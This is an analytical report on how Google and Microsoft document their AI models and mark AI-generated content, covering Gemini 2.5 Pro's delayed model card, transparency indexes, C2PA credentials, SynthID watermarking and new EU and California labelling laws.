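Google released the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Users know it by that date. *Gemini 2.5 Pro is disappointing*, a post on Google's developer forum, refers to the "03-25 release". *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. It called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and a breach of promises to the US government.

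On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card. It published one on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model and two days before its Hiroshima filing.

In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert found the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a longer report in late June.

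The dispute continued into the summer, when Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covered a complaint about the delay. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Fortune also reported that critics had thought the missing document apparently violated several pledges, including a voluntary code of conduct on AI from October 2023. Judging by the date and description, this is very probably the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which Google was about to report on.

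Google's reply does not fully answer the complaint, which was that people were using the model before they could read its test results. Google's better argument is that the model was a preview, so results could change before the final version. That is a fair reason to delay a long technical report, but a weaker reason to delay a short model card, because people who use a preview are exposed to that version's risks.

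Google's filing correctly stated that the company releases model cards, but it did not mention that the latest card at the time had come three weeks after the model. The later documentation also had gaps. The AI Agent Index, which is hosted at MIT and covers the safety documentation of AI agents, records that Google mentions outside red teamers for the Gemini app without naming them.

### Documentation of newer models

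Google has continued to publish model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' cards into trading cards, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is evidence that Google documented both models, but not of how promptly it did so.

Microsoft has more of its own models to document than it did in April 2025. MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, went first to selected customers and then entered public preview in August 2026. In its 2026 report, Microsoft names harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main risks it looked for in this model, but gives no test results alongside them.

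Microsoft writes much more about its image generators. While testing MAI-Image-1, the team found that the model might add children to scenes such as people jumping on a trampoline, even when the user had not asked for them. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. For MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand and found that only "a very small number" were potentially harmful. The review may have been thorough, but Microsoft does not give the number, so this account is less useful than the Phi-4 result from a year earlier.

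Microsoft has also extended its documentation to more products, issuing 20 cards for applications and platform services between January 2026 and the publication of its report. The cards use new templates that explain what customers should do to use each product responsibly.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers one kind of disclosure, such as how much computing power went into training, which outsiders tested the model before release, or how the company reports misuse incidents. A high score means that a company is open about its practices, whether or not those practices are good.

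Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 and placed Google in the middle group of seven. That group averaged 36, compared with about 41 for all 13 companies. Google's score was six points lower than in 2024, and it earned no points for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. However, their *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, published by Stanford HAI, singles out Google's conduct and describes its documents for Gemini 2.5 as significantly delayed. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

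Microsoft submitted a report for the 2024 edition of the index but has no score in the 2025 edition, so the latest results don't allow a direct comparison between the two companies. Google cites its participation in the index in its Hiroshima filing, and it took part again in 2025.

All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Google, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is lowest, and they raise the possibility of regulation.

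### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosures that were voluntary in the filings. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, though they need not make all of it public.

Microsoft published a training data summary and a model card for MAI-Image-1 under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI rules. In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft had said it planned to give more detail on training content in the second half of that year, so outsiders can compare this plan with what it did.

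California's AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose information about training data. Before the law took effect, Microsoft published training data summaries for MAI-Image-1 and Phi-4-Reasoning, among other models. In its Hiroshima filing, it had said only that its model documents "typically" include high-level information on data sources, while Google had pointed to its model cards and technical reports. Even where these laws apply, a summary can be too general to show whether a particular book or website was in the data.

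California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals more directly with safety. Since January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. If the law had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google would probably have had to publish such a report when it released the model, instead of three weeks later. Many of Microsoft's smaller models would fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but not directly to the public.

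## How each company marks AI-generated content

In question 5.b, the OECD asks whether organisations use labels, watermarks or similar methods to help people identify AI-generated content, and whether they follow international standards. Model cards help people who already know which model they are using, but people often don't know whether an image they see on social media is AI-generated.

Google and Microsoft both say they mark AI-generated content, and both name two techniques, Content Credentials and watermarks. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record a file's origin and edits. Watermarks are signals hidden in the content itself, and Google calls its family of them SynthID. Neither company's report explains how these techniques work.

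### Content Credentials

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes the process.

Suppose an AI tool generates a picture of a flooded street. The tool writes a manifest, a record that might include which model made the picture and when. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes, and adds the hash to the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches the signed manifest to the file.

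Anyone with suitable software can then check the file. The software checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The hashes won't match if someone has painted a boat into the flooded street, and the signature will fail if someone has rewritten the manifest to say that a camera took the picture.

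A successful check of a credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer told the truth.

The manifest's main weakness is that it is separate from the picture. Metadata often gets lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose, as *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out. The picture then looks the same but has no record. Most genuine photographs have no credentials either, so a viewer can infer very little from their absence.

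### SynthID in images

Google's image watermark uses two neural networks. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder looks for the resulting pattern. Google trains them to keep the changes invisible while making the pattern detectable after everyday edits such as cropping, compression and colour filters.

The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that could identify the model that made the image. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. A more visible watermark could hold more bits and survive more editing, but Google prioritized image quality. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same system for all its image models. Google can improve the decoder later, but it can't strengthen the watermark in images people have already downloaded.

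### SynthID in text

Google adds the watermark to text while the model is writing, because text has no pixels to adjust. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. SynthID changes only the draw:

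1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. It uses the seed to give each possible next token several scores, each either 0 or 1. The scores look like coin flips, but anyone with the key can compute them again.
3. It draws a set of candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round wins, and ties are broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token.

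A tournament with *m* rounds needs 2^*m* candidates, and the same word can appear among them more than once. For example, a two-round tournament could have four candidates to follow text ending in "they camped beside a quiet".

| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| river | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| stream | 20% | 1 | 1 |

The software draws four candidates: "lake", "river", "lake" and "stream". In round 1, "river" beats the first "lake" and "stream" beats the second. In round 2, "stream" beats "river", so the model writes "stream". If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would differ, and "lake" might win. Averaged over many seeds, each word keeps its original probability, so the method avoids making the text worse.

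To detect the watermark, the software recomputes the scores of every token in a text and takes their average:

Score = (sum of all scores) / (*m* × *T*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because its scores are effectively random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Watermarked text averages higher because words that score 1 tend to be chosen.

Short texts are hard to judge because chance affects their average score more. Suppose watermarked text averages 0.6 in the two-round version, and each word is one token. A 25-word passage has 50 scores, so an average of 0.6 means 30 ones. Unmarked text, whose scores are like coin flips, would reach that about one time in ten. A 400-word passage has 800 scores, and unmarked text would reach an average of 0.6 only about once in 100 million times. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments, which gives more evidence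 per word, although later rounds add less.

Predictable text is also difficult to watermark, so a short factual answer may contain almost no watermark. When two different words are paired in round 1, there is a three in four chance that at least one scores 1, so the winner's score averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 when a word is paired with itself. In the example, two random candidates differ 62 percent of the time, which gives a round 1 average of about 0.66. If the model gave one word a 98 percent probability, the candidates would differ only 4 percent of the time and the average would be 0.51.

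Editing weakens the signal further. Replacing one word also changes the seed for the next four, so the detector can compute the wrong scores for five words. A few corrections in a long essay have little effect, but heavy rewriting moves the average score back towards 0.5.

Google tested SynthID on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.02 percent or less, which was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that users didn't find the watermarked text worse, but the experiment didn't measure detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on smaller open models, where SynthID outperformed the best comparable methods.

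### What each company disclosed

Google reports that it extended its SynthID watermarking from images and audio to text and video from the Gemini app and website. It describes these tools as "still nascent and case-specific". Its "About this image" feature shows how other websites use and describe a picture, along with any metadata and SynthID watermark.

Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* reported in October 2024 that Google had also released its text watermark as open-source software. Developers can use it to recognise text from their own models. Detection depends on the key used for watermarking, so the release doesn't provide a single detector for every company's text.

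Google reports that it sits on C2PA's steering committee and that Search, Ads and YouTube "are implementing" the latest version of the Content Credentials standard. It doesn't say that it attaches credentials to the images its own models generate.

Microsoft used metadata to mark AI-generated images before it added a watermark. It co-founded C2PA in 2021, and by 2023 it was attaching Content Credentials to every image made with OpenAI's DALL-E models in Azure OpenAI Service, Bing Image Creator, Copilot, Designer and Paint. Its social network LinkedIn automatically labels content that carries these credentials. In September 2024, Microsoft added an invisible watermark to DALL-E images from Azure OpenAI Service. It says "specialized tools" can identify the watermark but doesn't say who may use them. The filing doesn't describe a watermark for text.

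Microsoft also describes at length its work on the 2024 elections. It began piloting tools in March that year that let political campaigns, election authorities and news organisations add Content Credentials to their own genuine material. Microsoft and the company Truepic offered an app that signs photographs, video and audio as people record them. These tools help a campaign show that a video is real, which labels on AI content cannot do. Microsoft also opened a website where candidates could report deepfakes on its consumer services.

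Microsoft writes that generative AI did less damage to the 2024 elections than people had expected, partly because of precautions by governments, non-profits and companies. That may be right, but Microsoft doesn't say how many campaigns used its tools or how many deepfakes candidates reported, so readers can't judge from the filing how much those tools helped.

### Combining the two techniques

A manifest can hold a detailed history of a file but is easily lost with the file's metadata. Companies can store a copy of each manifest in a database and put its reference number in a watermark, which holds little information but can survive when metadata is lost. A checker can then read the number from an image's pixels and retrieve the manifest. Microsoft mentions this use of its watermark in its filing.

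After recovering the record, the checker compares the picture's hash with the one in the stored manifest. If only the metadata is missing, the hashes match and the checker can trust the result. If someone has also cropped the picture, the watermark may still lead to the record, but the hashes won't match. The checker then knows where the picture probably came from but can't confirm what has changed since.

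### How reliable the marks are

Neither filing gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a removal rate. Google had published detection results for text six months before it filed, so it could have included some.

Google later published figures for images too. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. The detector found 99.98 percent of marked images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. With each edit at its most severe, it found 99.72 percent. These results are excellent, but Google ran the test itself, on a version that differs from the one in its own products. The test also covered ordinary edits, which a watermark survives much more easily than deliberate attacks.

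Even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes when a platform checks many images. If a platform checked a million unmarked photographs and 10,000 marked images at these rates, it would find nearly all the marked images but also flag about 1,000 photographs by mistake. About one flag in eleven would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more marked images.

The same test included InvisMark, a watermark whose code Microsoft has published. The detector identified every unedited image but only about 70 percent of edited ones. Microsoft doesn't say in its filing whether Azure uses InvisMark, and a competitor chose the edits, so the figure is a poor guide to Microsoft's products. Microsoft claims that its Azure watermark resists "common modifications", but the test shows that such resistance can mean very different things.

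Independent research is less encouraging than Google's test. Young and colleagues cite outside teams that removed watermarks from images and audio almost completely, with little loss of quality. They conclude that skilled attackers can defeat even the most robust invisible watermarks. For text, they describe every current method as vulnerable to rewording and weaker on short passages, citing work that includes an outside assessment of SynthID. Watermarks are therefore much more useful for identifying content that nobody has tried to disguise than for catching deliberate deception.

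### The study Microsoft announced

Microsoft says in its filing that its Aether Committee, an internal group on responsible AI, was leading a study of how robust these technologies are. The report by Young and colleagues, which Microsoft published in February 2026, is very probably the result of that study, although it credits a different internal programme, LASER. The filing and the report both concern images, audio and video, cover technical and social attacks, and use the phrase "rough edges".

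The study examined Content Credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a hash that stays the same after small edits, so a company can compare a file with a database of known content. The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin, and all 20 relied on a valid manifest whose hash matched the file. Some combinations are far more common than others, so the share of real files that would pass may not be a third.

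Young and colleagues recommend linking manifests with watermarks. They found that fingerprints cannot provide high confidence but may still help investigators. They also warn about credentials from ordinary offline devices, because a computer's owner can often tamper with the software that signs files. Cameras need secure hardware to produce trustworthy records.

The study also covers attacks that turn an accurate label into a misleading one. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph. A crude checker might then report the photograph as AI-generated, and people could dismiss a real event as fake. A better checker would show the original and mark the edited area. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators.

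That advice would prevent some mistakes, but the public would get no result for most files until more companies adopt the standard. The researchers recognise this problem and worry that people might come to distrust genuine pictures without credentials, including evidence of human rights abuses.

Some AI content will never have a mark, because anyone can run an open model without adding one. Investigators can check such content with detectors that look for signs of AI generation. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95 percent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but they call this speculation. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70 percent on difficult tests, so more than 30 percent of the content they flagged as AI-generated was not.

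### Public tools and wider adoption

Google has made its watermarks easier to check since April 2025. Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a website that scans images, audio, video and text and highlights any watermarked parts it finds. Google tested the website with journalists and media professionals. In November 2025, Google opened image checks to users of the Gemini app. By then Google had watermarked over 20 billion pieces of content, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

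The Gemini app can now also check video and audio. For video, Google says the app reports which segments contain a watermark and whether the watermark is in the sound or the picture. Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" in the answer, so users could confuse a watermark reading with the chatbot's inference. Techlicious reports that Google is adding checks to Chrome and to Circle to Search, its visual search tool on Android.

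A watermark does little for the public if only its owner can read it, but people who want to defeat a watermark can learn from a public detector's results. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before companies open such detectors to everyone.

Google has also moved towards using both techniques. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025) reported that Google was adding C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google Ads. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app now reads Content Credentials as well as SynthID, so it can help check some content from other companies. A negative result doesn't show that an image is real, since the image may come from a model that uses neither technique.

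After Microsoft's study came out, The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether the company would follow its own recommendations. Microsoft later said in its 2026 transparency report that it is pairing watermarks with C2PA metadata across "relevant product surfaces" and building central tools to monitor this. That matches the study's main recommendation, but Microsoft doesn't list the products or say what share of its AI content carries both marks.

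According to Techlicious, more than 500 companies, including Adobe and Meta, use C2PA, and companies other than Google now use SynthID. Camera makers such as Nikon, Leica and Canon have released models that support C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 phone supports it too. C2PA began certifying products in 2025, which should help anyone checking content decide which signers to trust.

### Labelling laws in the EU and California

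Marking AI content was voluntary for both companies under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, but legislators have begun to require it. Young and colleagues describe the rules and dates as they stood in January 2026, when California was still amending its law.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Text may be the hardest for Microsoft to mark. Content Credentials work for text only in formats that support metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs, so they don't help once someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email.

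The California AI Transparency Act sets duties in stages:

| Start date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks |
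| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users add provenance data to what they record |

The 2027 duties on platforms will probably cover Google's YouTube and Microsoft's LinkedIn. They address a problem that AI developers can't solve alone, because a credential does little good if the platform removes it or never shows it.

California also requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues argue that current technology cannot meet that standard, since novices can remove visible labels and experts can remove hidden ones. Microsoft has an interest in lighter rules, but the outside research supports its technical point. How strict the requirement is in practice will depend largely on how regulators interpret "technically feasible". Regulators could more easily set a reasonable standard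 if companies published removal rates for their watermarks.
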